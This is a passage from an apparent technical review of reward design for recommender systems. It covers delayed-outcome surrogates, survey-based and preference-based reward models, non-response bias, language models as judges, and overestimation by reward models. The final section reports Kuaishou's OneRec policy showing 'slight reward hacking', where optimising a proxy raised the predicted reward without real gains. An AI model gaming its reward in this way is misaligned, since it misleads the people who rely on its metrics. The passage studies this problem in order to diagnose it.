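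A simplified calculation shows the principle. Suppose that listeners to past shows came back on 5 of the following 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days between shows. Suppose also that a show's first-week figure had a correlation ρ of 0.8 with its final figure. If both follow bell curves and a new show's first week is one standard deviation above average, the updated prediction is

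mean = 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6 days

standard deviation = 2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.2 days

The algorithm can already favour this show while remaining unsure about it. Listeners might then lose interest, leaving the show only average after 30 days. If the correlation at that age is 0.95, a prediction from the 30-day figure would be 5.0 days with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the early enthusiasm would have little effect on it.

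An abstract published by the University of Cambridge (2025) describes a later version of this work, which includes a proven limit on how much reward the algorithm loses while it learns. The limit depends on how informative the early evidence is. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the target outcome was repeated engagement with a podcast over two months. The method significantly outperformed both rewarding short-term proxies and waiting for the full outcome.

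Amazon's progressive horizon learning is similar, but uses a neural network with separate outputs for several time horizons. To improve 60-day retention, for example, it could also predict retention after 1, 7, 14 and 30 days. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so early signs can affect the longer predictions. Training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ λₜ mᵢₜ f(yᵢₜ, ŷᵢₜ)

where f measures the error between the outcome y and the prediction ŷ for recommendation i at horizon t, and λₜ sets the importance of that horizon. The mask mᵢₜ is 1 if the outcome has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. A recommendation made ten days ago therefore trains the 1-day and 7-day predictions immediately, and begins to train the 14-day prediction four days later.

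The recommender uses the longest horizon for which it has enough outcomes (10,000, for instance) and accurate enough predictions. It therefore relies on a short-term surrogate only until a longer-term one is ready.

Yi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten items and 5,000 recommendations a day, where the goal was 30-day retention. Policies that waited for the full outcome had to recommend at random for the first 31 days. Policies trained on 1-day retention had to do so for only two days but eventually fell behind, and in one scenario a simple policy of this kind was almost always worse than choosing at random. The progressive policies also needed only two days of random recommendations, and they were ahead of all the others by about day 15, before any 30-day outcome had arrived.

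In a live test, the progressive method increased 30-day subscription retention by 0.68% over a version that Amazon's staff had configured by hand. A bandit trained on a short-term surrogate increased it by 0.21%. The standard error was 0.12 percentage points for each, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the bandit was a simpler, linear model, and the progressive method used a network already trained on years of customer behaviour, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the longer horizons.

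### Downstream rewards at Pinterest

At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues screened hundreds of possible surrogates for retention. Each had to predict later visits, be observable during or soon after the session, and remain predictive when the model also included related behaviours.

As with clicks, the evidence on variety changed when actions were measured per image shown, relative to the user's usual rate. Brief interactions with many categories became a negative sign, while saving or exploring images in many categories remained positive. This suggests that a count of topics alone would be a poor reward. It doesn't contradict the Google result, because Google's reward also required people to consume the new item.

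When a Pinterest user opens an image, the service shows a page of related images, and the user can continue from one to another. The team rewards the original recommendation for valuable actions further along this path:

R = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻¹ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the value of the action at step i, such as a save, a download or a screenshot. Suppose a picture of a kitchen knife leads a user to save something at step 2 and download something at step 4. If a save is worth 1, a download is worth 2 and γ is 0.9, the picture earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.729 × 2 ≈ 2.36. Opening an image or leaving earns nothing by itself. The ranking model learns to predict such rewards and adds them to its predictions of immediate responses, so Pinterest can use them without reinforcement learning.

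The case for this reward relies on two correlations. Saves precede longer sessions, and longer sessions precede quicker returns. The cliffhanger example shows how such correlations can stop holding when a policy trains on them. In live tests on Pinterest's home feed, though, rewarding downloads and screenshots increased successful sessions (those with at least one meaningful action) by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. The increase in weekly active users is more persuasive, because the reward directly encourages some of the actions that make a session successful.

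Rewarding new interests also increased engagement. The team doubled the training weight of images that users engaged with and that differed enough from their past interests. Home-feed saves rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest rose by 0.18%.

The team tried to penalise bad recommendations using a surrogate that failed in practice. People often open an image and close it almost immediately without doing anything else. The team treated visits shorter than one second as a bad sign and trained the ranking model to avoid them. Home-feed metrics improved at first, but over a longer period retention trends became negative for people who used Pinterest less regularly. Engagement elsewhere in the app also fell.

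Further analysis showed that the cut-off should differ between groups. The chance of a useful action rose sharply after regular users had looked at an image for about a second, but after only about half a second for less regular users. The uniform rule had therefore penalised some images that less regular users found useful. In a month-long test, separate cut-offs increased successful sessions by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. A shorter test limited to the home feed would not have revealed the original problem.

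### Search satisfaction at Kuaishou

Search provides even less feedback than a feed, because people often leave once they find what they want. On Kuaishou, clicks, likes and other positive responses are about a tenth as dense in search as in the feed. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, therefore built a reward from what users do after a search:

r = (1 − reformulated) × [ α exp(−g/T) + (1 − α) × returned ]

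"Reformulated" is 1 if the user follows up with a related query, which suggests the first results were unsatisfactory. "Returned" is 1 if they search again the next day. The gap g is the time until their next search, divided by that user's typical gap. The team set α to 0.5. T controls how quickly the reward falls as the gap grows.

Suppose T = 1 and a user's typical gap is 20 hours. If they search at nine in the evening and again at seven the next morning, g is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 = 0.80. Another user, whose typical gap is 120 hours, comes back after 60. Their g is also 0.5, but they didn't return the next day, so their reward is 0.30. Dividing by the typical gap removes one advantage of frequent users, but the next-day term gives them another. If either user had rephrased their query, their reward would have been zero.

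The team fitted a reward model to these scores, giving more weight to examples followed by more clicks and long plays. The policy chooses how to combine predictions such as click and long-play rates into a ranking. During training it tries several combinations for the same query, so a model has to score the lists that users never saw. Its total reward adds predicted satisfaction to a measure of immediate engagement, with penalties for irrelevant results.

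In a two-month live test, the new system reduced reformulated queries by 0.319% and increased watch time by 0.611% compared with a policy trained for engagement. Its advantage in search retention also tended to grow over the 60 days. The two systems differed in training method and network as well as reward, so the test can't show how much the reward contributed. In offline experiments, removing the satisfaction reward lowered both satisfaction and retention scores, but learned models produced those scores.

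The choice of α has weaker support. The team picked the value that maximised the sum of the reward's correlations with its own two components, the gap and the next-day return. This balances the components but doesn't test which one better reflects satisfaction. Comparing the reward with survey answers would be a more direct check.

### Predicting missing feedback at Netflix

Netflix's goal is for members to be satisfied enough to keep subscribing. Pan and colleagues consider it impractical to optimise retention alone, so Netflix uses a proxy reward made from several responses to each title:

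r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)

Some of these responses come late, and others never come because many people finish a show without rating it. Netflix predicts the missing responses from everything the member has done so far, then calculates the reward from the observed and predicted responses.

Suppose a play is worth 0.2, finishing the show is worth 0.5 and a thumbs-up is worth 0.3. After one day, a member has watched a few minutes, and the models predict a 30% chance that they will finish and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up. The reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. A week later, the member has seen most of the episodes, the predicted chances have risen to 90% for finishing and 25% for a thumbs-up, and the reward is 0.725. The policy could start learning from the recommendation on the first day, and each later round of training uses a better estimate.

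Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this reward still depends only on observed behaviour, because the predictions are based on that behaviour. They prefer it to a formula that computes the reward directly from early behaviour because people can reason about it more easily. A team can discuss how much a thumbs-up should count without knowing how a neural network predicts one from the first evening's viewing. The predictions can also help correct for differences in who gives feedback.

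Netflix improves the reward by trial and error. The team forms a hypothesis about what satisfies members, changes the formula, trains a new policy and runs an A/B test. The tests often reveal a proxy error, in which a model with better inputs or a better architecture predicts the proxy more accurately, yet satisfaction stays flat or falls because the policy has become better at optimising the wrong reward. Netflix then adjusts the reward and tests the improved model again.

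*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses learned rewards to train a recommender built on a large language model. The system converts a member's history into text, and the model scores every title in the catalogue. Reward models estimate how strongly each past engagement predicts long-term outcomes such as return visits and wider exploration. Other rewards serve business aims, such as balancing films against games and live events, so a high reward doesn't always mean a member benefited.

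Each example's combined reward becomes a weight w in the training loss:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is a title the member engaged with. An example with w = 2 counts twice as much as one with w = 1. The model therefore still learns to imitate recorded choices, but those that seem valuable in the long term influence it more.

This resembles REINFORCE without importance weights and has the same weakness unless the rewards also correct for exposure. In the two-item example, tripling the weight of every click on B would raise B's share of recommendations only from 1.6% to 4.6%.

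Netflix chose this method because it is simple, stable and inexpensive, and easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning. The team had also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several outputs for the same input. GRPO performed better than ordinary supervised training in preliminary experiments, but was too expensive for a model that Netflix has to retrain often. The choice therefore doesn't show that weighted training produces better recommendations.

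In a four-week live test, GenRec increased Netflix's core metric by 0.006% over the existing recommender, using about a fortieth as many labelled examples. The gain was statistically significant at that scale. But the two systems used entirely different models, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the reward weights.

### A rule for choosing

A team can compare how long an outcome takes to arrive, how long it takes to collect enough outcomes to overcome the noise, and how soon changes to the product make old data misleading.

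The team should wait for real outcomes if the delay plus the time needed to collect data is much shorter than the time between major changes. Suppose the outcome is a return within seven days, two weeks of data are enough, and the feed changes substantially twice a year. The policy can then learn from real outcomes after three weeks and use what it learned for months.

If collecting data is quick but waiting for the outcome takes up most of the time between changes to the service, the team should predict the outcome and update the prediction as evidence arrives. For example, if a service changes every three months, waiting 60 days for an outcome leaves only a month to use the results. The log still contains enough completed outcomes to train the predictor, which can use early evidence to supply rewards from the first few days.

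If the outcome is too noisy to learn from before the product changes, a model trained to predict it will also perform poorly. The team should then choose a narrower outcome, as Spotify did, or a surrogate. The best surrogates are those that moved in the same direction as the real outcome for each major group of users in earlier randomised tests. A redesign can break that relationship, so the team should recheck it after every major change.

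## Learning a reward from surveys and comparisons

A team that wants to use the user's own verdict on a video as the reward will almost never have that verdict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views and that users answer fewer than 2% of these surveys, which works out to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer at most about once every 50 days.

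In principle, a team could still train directly on the answers by counting each one 10,000 times and giving all other views a reward of zero. This is unbiased if every viewer is equally likely to answer. But if 70% of viewers are satisfied, the variance of one view's reward is about 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if everybody answered. Training would therefore need about 33,000 times as many views for the same precision, or 10,000 times as many with the best baseline. The missing answers will never arrive, so the team needs some kind of model to predict them from the answers of similar people about similar videos.

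### Google's satisfaction network

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind on a large Google platform. The platform asked users to give an item they had recently viewed one to five stars, and about 2% responded. Only about one in several thousand recorded interactions had a rating.

The team first checked whether it needed ratings by comparing them with completion (the share of an item that the user got through) in more than two million interactions. Items with higher ratings had higher median completion. But ratings varied widely among interactions with the same level of completion, so two people can watch the same share of a video and feel quite differently about it. Some of this variation is probably noise. Still, time spent on an item predicted its rating less well than knowing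 which item it was.

The satisfaction network shares most of its parameters with the policy. The policy network turns the user's history, the time of day and the type of device into a list of numbers that describes the user, and it learns a similar list for every item. The satisfaction network takes both lists as input and uses a few layers of its own to predict the probability of a four- or five-star rating. There are too few ratings to learn good descriptions of millions of items, but the policy's much larger training data is enough to do so.

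Sharing parameters could also do harm, because a small, unrepresentative set of ratings might distort the descriptions that the policy relies on. The team therefore blocked the satisfaction network's gradients before they reached the shared parameters, so the ratings change only that network's own layers.

Most ratings were high, so a network could be right most of the time by predicting that everyone is satisfied. To prevent this, the team gave ratings of one to three stars extra weight in training. Weights of 3 and 5 worked best, and much larger ones made the predictions less accurate. The extra weight also lowers the predicted probabilities, so the team had to correct them afterwards. Suppose 80% of ratings for a certain kind of video are good. With a weight of 5 on the bad ones, the network would learn to output

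0.8 / (0.8 + 5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.44

Multiplying the odds by 5 restores the original figure: 0.44/0.56 × 5 ≈ 4, which is a probability of 0.8.

The reward combines recorded engagement with predicted satisfaction p̂:

reward = engagement × p̂ if p̂ is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a user watches 40 seconds of the knife video, with a predicted satisfaction of 0.9, and 60 seconds of the celebrity scandal, with a predicted satisfaction of 0.6. Plain multiplication gives both a reward of 36. With the cut-off, the knife video still gets 36 but the scandal gets nothing. In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the cut-off did both. Its disadvantage is that a small prediction error near the cut-off can change the reward a great deal. A video with a predicted satisfaction of 0.74 gets nothing,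 however long the user watches it.

The satisfaction network's predictions are close to guesses at the start of training, so the policy trains on engagement alone until the network has learned to predict ratings. The team then adds predicted satisfaction to the reward.

### A month of live testing

The team tested the new reward for over a month in one of the components that select candidates for a separate ranking model. The control group had the same kind of policy with a reward based only on engagement. This tests the reward more directly than the experiments at Ant Group and Pinterest, where the comparison systems didn't plan ahead.

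| Measure | Change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Five-star answers | +0.48% | Survey answers |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% | Survey answers |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% | Recorded engagement and a second satisfaction model |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% | Recorded engagement and a second satisfaction model |
| Likes | +0.53% | Recorded behaviour |
| Dislikes | −1.11% | Recorded behaviour |
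| Dismissals | −3.03% | Recorded behaviour |

Too few people answered the survey to measure engagement this way, so the team used a second satisfaction model. Its architecture and most of its inputs differed from those of the network in the reward, so the policy wasn't simply scoring well on its own reward model. But the second model also predicts survey answers, so both models could share any error that comes from who answers. The team also used the second model's scores to choose between designs. For instance, predicting whether a rating would be good worked better than predicting the number of stars, but the team suspects this was partly because the second model had been trained in a similar way.

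The survey answers and the recorded behaviour don't have this problem. The fall in dismissals is especially persuasive because the satisfaction network never used likes, dislikes or dismissals as inputs or training targets. A later paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports the same experiment with the same figures, so it adds no new evidence.

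### What to ask

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the survey question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The old rules for identifying a user's interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning users said fewer than half of the selected videos matched. The new model raised precision to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the matching videos, up from 45.4%.

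The model is a small layer on top of the main ranking system. Its inputs include that system's predictions of what the user will do, so it mostly has to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a good survey answer. This takes much less data than learning about users and videos from scratch.

In Meta's live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These effects are much larger than Google's, but Meta used the new score in both candidate selection and the final ranking, whereas Google changed the reward of only one candidate selector.

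In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared this question with two others on a large social media platform. One asked whether the video was worth the user's time, and the other asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected about 60,000 to 75,000 answers to each question in 18 countries, then added the questions one at a time to a model that predicted whether the user would come back the next day.

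| Information added to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. A single recommendation has far too small an effect on whether someone returns to explain the gain of five percentage points. The answer probably also reflects how the person feels about the app in general, or how often they use it, which would help predict who returns without identifying the videos that bring them back.

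The live test is therefore better evidence. The team trained a simple model to predict the answers, leaving out neutral answers because they made its predictions worse. Videos with a predicted probability of a positive answer above 0.76 got a fixed boost in the ranking, and those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the probability fell. Uncertain predictions, between those two thresholds, had no effect.

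Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% margin of error of 0.026, so the effect on retention was barely distinguishable from zero. Reports of bad content showed a clear drop of 1.36%. Bakhshi and colleagues note that a test of this length can't show long-term effects.

### Who answers

A model trained on survey answers learns what the people who answer think. If they differ from everyone else, the model has **non-response bias**.

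Suppose a service shows 100,000 surveys to enthusiasts and 100,000 to casual users. Enthusiasts are satisfied 80% of the time and answer 4% of surveys. Casual users are satisfied 40% of the time and answer 1%. The service receives 4,000 answers from enthusiasts, 3,200 of them positive, and 1,000 from casual users, 400 of them positive. Overall, 72% of the answers are positive, although the true satisfaction rate across both groups is 60%.

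The usual correction is the one for exposure bias: divide by the probability of being in the data. Each enthusiast's answer gets a weight of 1/0.04 = 25 and each casual user's a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The weighted share of positive answers is then

(3,200 × 25 + 400 × 100) / 200,000 = 60%

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok model that predicts survey answers about whether a video is enjoyable or inappropriate, for use in ranking. A second model predicts who will answer a survey, and its predictions serve as the response probabilities for weighting the answers. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before. After launch, dislikes fell by 2.57%, reports by 1.75% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. These figures cover the whole survey system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

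Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the respondents to resemble the surveyed population in age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. The two groups then differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every characteristic.

Both methods assume that similar people are equally likely to answer, whether or not they liked the video. Suppose instead that satisfied casual users answer 1.6% of surveys and dissatisfied ones only 0.6%. Casual users as a group still answer 1%, so the weights stay the same, but now 640 of their 1,000 answers are positive. The raw share of positive answers is 77%, and weighting reduces it only to 72%. The team can't detect this in its data because it doesn't know which of the people who didn't answer were dissatisfied. If 2% of people respond and 80% of their answers are positive, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6% unless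 the team makes assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

A team could look for this bias by making the survey more prominent for a random group of users. If more people answer and the average rating falls, satisfied users were probably more likely to answer the less prominent version. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspected this bias at Google, where most ratings were high. They corrected their predictions to match the ratings they received. If satisfied users were more likely to respond, too many videos would therefore have passed the 0.75 cut-off.

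Like other prediction errors, this bias is most harmful when it differs between videos. A video that infuriates people might prompt many of them to answer the survey, while a dull one might get no answers because everyone swipes past it.

Survey timing matters for the same reason. Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, which makes the answers better informed but excludes videos that people skip at once. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked about skipped videos. Without such answers, a model's predictions of how people feel about the videos they reject fastest are guesses.

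### Learning from comparisons

People may find it easier to say which of two sessions was better than to give each a score. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a reward. It assumes that a judge prefers session A to session B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards in each session. If the model predicts totals of 2.3 and 1.2, the difference is 1.1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.333) = 0.75.

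Training adjusts the reward model to make the judge's choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P. The loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29 if the judge picks A and −log 0.25 = 1.39 if the judge picks B. The gradient on each total is three times as large when the judge picks B.

Each comparison gives information only about the sessions' total rewards, so the model needs many overlapping comparisons to work out which videos made a session better. The size of a reward difference depends on how consistently judges agree. The difference is 1.1 if 75% of judges prefer A, and 2.9 if 95% do. A slight improvement that every judge notices can therefore raise the reward more than a large one that judges disagree about.

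Adding the same amount to every video's reward doesn't change comparisons between sessions of equal length, so these comparisons can't show whether watching one more video is good or bad for the user. This matters when the policy can influence how long people stay, because if every video has a positive reward, longer sessions get a higher total reward.

### PrefRec and its scripted judge

*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to logs from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform. Its full title refers to "human preferences", and the paper suggests that crowdsourced workers could supply them, but in the experiments a short program made all the choices.

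The program scored each session by dividing the number of requests for recommendations by the user's average per session and rounding down, up to a maximum of 5. If someone averaged 10 requests, a session with 25 scored 2 and one with 9 scored 0. A similar formula gave higher scores for returning sooner than usual. For each of 20,000 pairs of users, the program added up each user's scores over a stretch of 100 recommendations and marked the stretch with the higher total as preferred.

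The reward model therefore learned to predict engagement, with all of engagement's error as a proxy. The experiment tests whether a model can take a rough judgement of 100 recommendations and divide the credit among them, which is a narrower question than whether it can learn from people. Using human judges might not have changed much, because someone who sees only a record of a stranger's activity can judge little except how active the stranger was. The paper's own example of a good history is one in which the user visits more often and watches more each time.

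Xue and colleagues estimated the resulting policy's score from logs, using capped importance weights. The policy scored 0.42 for session length, compared with 0.35 for the best other method, and 1.77 for visit frequency, compared with 1.14. The other methods also had no explicit rewards to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether training directly on the session scores would have worked as well. Training the reward model before the policy helped, as it did at Google. Continuing to update the reward model while the policy trained also helped.

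### Survey pairs at Kuaishou

Li and colleagues build comparisons from users' own survey answers. Users can answer the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Each comparison pairs a satisfying video with a dissatisfying one, and the recommender should rank the satisfying video higher.

Like Google, Kuaishou separates training on scarce survey answers from training on plentiful behaviour data. The main network and a small set of added parameters each produce a representation of the user and the video. Predictions of both behaviour and survey answers use the sum of the two representations, but behaviour data updates only the main network's representation, while survey answers update only the added one. Kuaishou therefore blocks gradients in both directions, whereas Google blocked them in one.

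The survey pairs also train the main ranking through **direct preference optimisation** (DPO), a method from language-model training that doesn't need a separate reward model. It starts from a policy that maximises a reward r while staying close to a reference policy. For such a policy, the reward must equal

r(u, x) = β log( π(x|u) / π_ref(x|u) ) + a term that depends only on the user

where π(x|u) is the probability that the policy recommends video x to user u, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets how strongly the policy is held to it. When the Bradley–Terry formula compares two videos for the same user, the last term cancels. The comparisons can then train the policy itself. Suppose the reference recommends two videos 2% of the time each, and the policy has moved to 3% for the satisfying one and 1.5% for the other. With β = 0.1, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × log(1.5/0.75)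 = 0.07, which is a preference of only 52%, so training keeps widening the gap.

The reference is normally a frozen copy of an earlier policy, which would soon be out of date in a system that learns continuously. Kuaishou instead uses the part of the network that predicts survey answers, and replaces probabilities with the networks' scores. With these changes, the derivation no longer strictly applies, so the evidence that the method works has to come from tests.

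In offline tests on pairs from the survey, the system ranked videos better than the team's own version of Google's network. The team then compared it with Kuaishou's existing recommender for seven days in two parts of a short-video service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, so there was no sign of a trade-off between satisfaction and engagement. The new system also had extra parameters, so some of the improvement may not be due to the survey data.

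### Inferring the reward from behaviour

**Inverse reinforcement learning** looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, assuming that the behaviour was close to the best available. It needs no surveys or judges. *Learning to Recommend from Sparse Data via Generative User Feedback* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats the items that people clicked on or bought as the expert behaviour to imitate.

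The method is adversarial, training the recommender against a network called the reward estimator. The estimator learns to give high rewards to items that users chose and low rewards to the recommender's suggestions. The recommender learns to make suggestions that get high rewards, which makes them harder to tell from real choices. The reward also helps to generate artificial feedback, which the recommender uses as an extra input. The method improved several existing recommenders on public datasets of film and music preferences.

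In the standard version of this contest, the best possible reward estimator outputs

p_user / (p_user + p_recommender)

for an item that makes up a share p_user of real choices and p_recommender of recommendations. If a user chooses gardening videos 12% of the time and the recommender suggests them 4% of the time, the output is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. Once the recommender also reaches 12%, the output falls to 0.5, and a perfect imitation gets 0.5 for everything. The output measures what the current recommender is getting wrong, so it can help with training but makes a poor permanent record of what the user values.

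Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose someone picks cooking videos 80% of the time and prank videos 20% of the time. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for cooking must be log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the reward for pranks. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit, and so do 101.39 and 100. If the person chooses more erratically than the formula assumes, the true difference is larger. A reward of zero for everything also fits if the person has no preference and just happens to watch that way.

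Wang and colleagues point out that rewards for behaviour outside the record are even less constrained, since they only have to be lower than the reward for the recorded behaviour. In a recommender, this turns exposure bias into apparent dislike, because items that users were never shown receive lower rewards. The team adds a penalty that favours rewards of a certain mathematical form. This helps to select one reward from the many that fit the data, but it isn't evidence that the selected reward matches what people value.

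More behavioural data can't show whether people endorse their own choices. An algorithm built on the assumption that people choose well will treat the impulsive viewing modelled by Kleinberg and colleagues as a sign of what viewers value. With a survey, viewers can at least say whether they endorse what they watched.

### Language models as judges

A language model could in principle read a user's history and a video's description and estimate how satisfied the user would be. This would produce an estimate for any recommendation without relying on users to answer a survey. The evidence so far, mostly from outside video feeds, suggests that these models need real users' answers to learn from.

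*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four models on personalised research reports. The models received the same material as the users, along with definitions and six examples, and had to predict whether each user would like a given part of the output. Users had liked two thirds of the parts. None of the models did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

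Models that haven't been fine-tuned on human judgements can also give scores that are too uniform. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), which studies recommendations for groups, a standard Llama model gave satisfaction scores with a standard deviation of 0.48, compared with about 1.6 for people. Fine-tuning another model on human judgements raised the figure above 1.55. But a realistic spread doesn't show that a model can predict each person's satisfaction, because randomly shuffling people's scores would leave the spread unchanged.

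*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter check. The language model scores items that the same users have already rated, and the researchers measure how far its scores are from the users' ratings. They also rank several recommenders by each set of scores and check whether the two rankings agree. A judge could pass the second check and still be unsuitable as a reward, because a policy trains on the individual scores, and errors about individual users can cancel out when researchers compare whole systems.

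*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. It studies the AI-generated summaries that appear above search results. Its judge model takes the query, the summary and the user's actions as input. All three matter because the same action can have opposite meanings. Someone who reads a web page for more than 30 seconds after seeing the summary may have found the summary useless, or it may have made them curious. The model first classifies each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neither, then predicts a rating from one to five.

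The team trained a small model by reinforcement learning on 5,271 searches that users had rated, and tested it on another 1,318. The small model earned reward for predicting the right rating and, on searches where a more capable language model had predicted the rating correctly, for agreeing with that model about what the important actions meant.

| Judge | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points |
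|---|---|---|
| Best untrained language model, query and summary only | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Best conventional model, with behaviour | 0.41 | 1.26 |
| Trained language model, with behaviour | 0.46 | 1.08 |

The trained model predicted ratings better than much larger models that had neither the behaviour data nor the training. But its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, so they account for only about a fifth of the variation, and they were off by more than a point on average. The ratings came from a pop-up survey, so any bias in who chose to answer carries over to the model.

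## Stopping the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model

Training moves a policy towards items with high predicted rewards, and some of those predictions are high only because the reward model is wrong. This can happen even if the model is right on average.

### Why the winning item is usually overrated

Suppose users would watch an average of 50% of each video in a group, so the videos are equally good. A reward model predicts this share for each video with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The expected error is zero for a video picked at random, but a policy that recommends the video with the highest prediction always picks the one with the largest positive error.

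| Videos to choose from | Expected overestimate of the winner | Winner's predicted watch share | True watch share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 52.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 57.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 66.2% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 points | 74.3% | 50% |

If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, the expected overestimate is σ/√π for two videos and at most σ√(2 log N) for N videos. The expected overestimate therefore grows slowly once the catalogue is large, and halving the model's errors halves it.

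Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. In the example it only makes the forecast too high, since every video is equally good. When videos differ in quality, the policy also makes worse choices. If true watch shares vary with a standard deviation of τ, only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's predicted lead over the average video is real. With τ and σ both at 5 points, the winner among 100 videos has a predicted lead of 17.7 points and a real lead of 8.9. Selecting by the true values would have given a lead of 12.5 points.

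### Items outside the logs

A model is much less accurate about items that rarely appear in its training data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a log with many trials of one action, whose true average reward is 1, and a single trial of another, whose true average is 0. If the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, choosing the action with the higher recorded average picks the wrong one about 16% of the time. Adding a billion trials of the better action would not help, because the error comes from having only one trial of the worse one.

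A generative recommender can propose many items of the second kind. Suppose it can choose among ten familiar videos and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The familiar videos have a true watch share of 55% and prediction errors of about 1 point, while the unfamiliar ones have a true share of 50% and errors of about 5 points. The highest prediction will be about 56.5% among the familiar videos and 66.2% among the unfamiliar ones, so the policy will recommend an unfamiliar video. This raises the predicted reward by almost 10 points but lowers the true watch share by 5. Blocking that video would achieve little, because about 97 of the unfamiliar videos have predictions above 56.5%.

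### P-Score and the view-through test at Kuaishou

The P-Score in *OneRec Technical Report* merges the outputs of separate predictors for each engagement label, such as a long view or a like. The final network also receives descriptions of the user and the video, and outputs a single number p. Training compares p with all the labels at once by minimising

L = −Σₖ wₖ [ yₖ log p + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − p) ]

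where yₖ is 1 if the user gave response k and 0 if not, and wₖ is a weight that the team sets. If qₖ is the true probability of response k, the loss is smallest when

p = Σₖ wₖ qₖ / Σₖ wₖ

For example, with a weight of 1 on long views and 3 on likes, a video with a 60% chance of a long view and a 5% chance of a like should score (0.6 + 0.15)/4 ≈ 0.19. A perfectly fitted P-Score would therefore be a weighted average with the same weights for every user, and would differ between users only because the probabilities do. The team adjusted the weights until the P-Score predicted every label better, which tests accuracy but not whether the weights reflect what users value.

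To study the training method, the team used a simpler reward, the view-through rate, which is an existing ranking model's predicted probability that the user will watch the video. One version of the policy learned from candidate videos generated by a fixed, pre-trained recommender. The other learned from its own candidates, so it could move on to high-scoring videos that the fixed recommender would hardly ever propose. The table shows changes relative to Kuaishou's traditional recommender in live tests.

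| Source of candidates | Predicted view-through rate | Watch time | App Stay Time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained recommender | 0.2262 | +5.35% | +1.51% | −13.51% |
| Current policy | 0.2389 | +6.19% | +1.56% | −13.89% |

Sampling from the current policy raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but App Stay Time by only 0.05 percentage points. Kuaishou normally treats a change of 0.1% in App Stay Time as statistically significant, so this difference is too small to count as an improvement. The team says a poorly defined reward led to "slight reward hacking".

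That reading is reasonable, but the test doesn't show which kind of error was responsible. Watch time rose by 0.84 points, so some of the predicted viewing was probably real. Longer views may have replaced time that users would have spent elsewhere in the app. In that case, the predictions could have been accurate and the reward a poor proxy. Comparing predicted and recorded view-through rates for the same recommendations would help show which kind of error it was.

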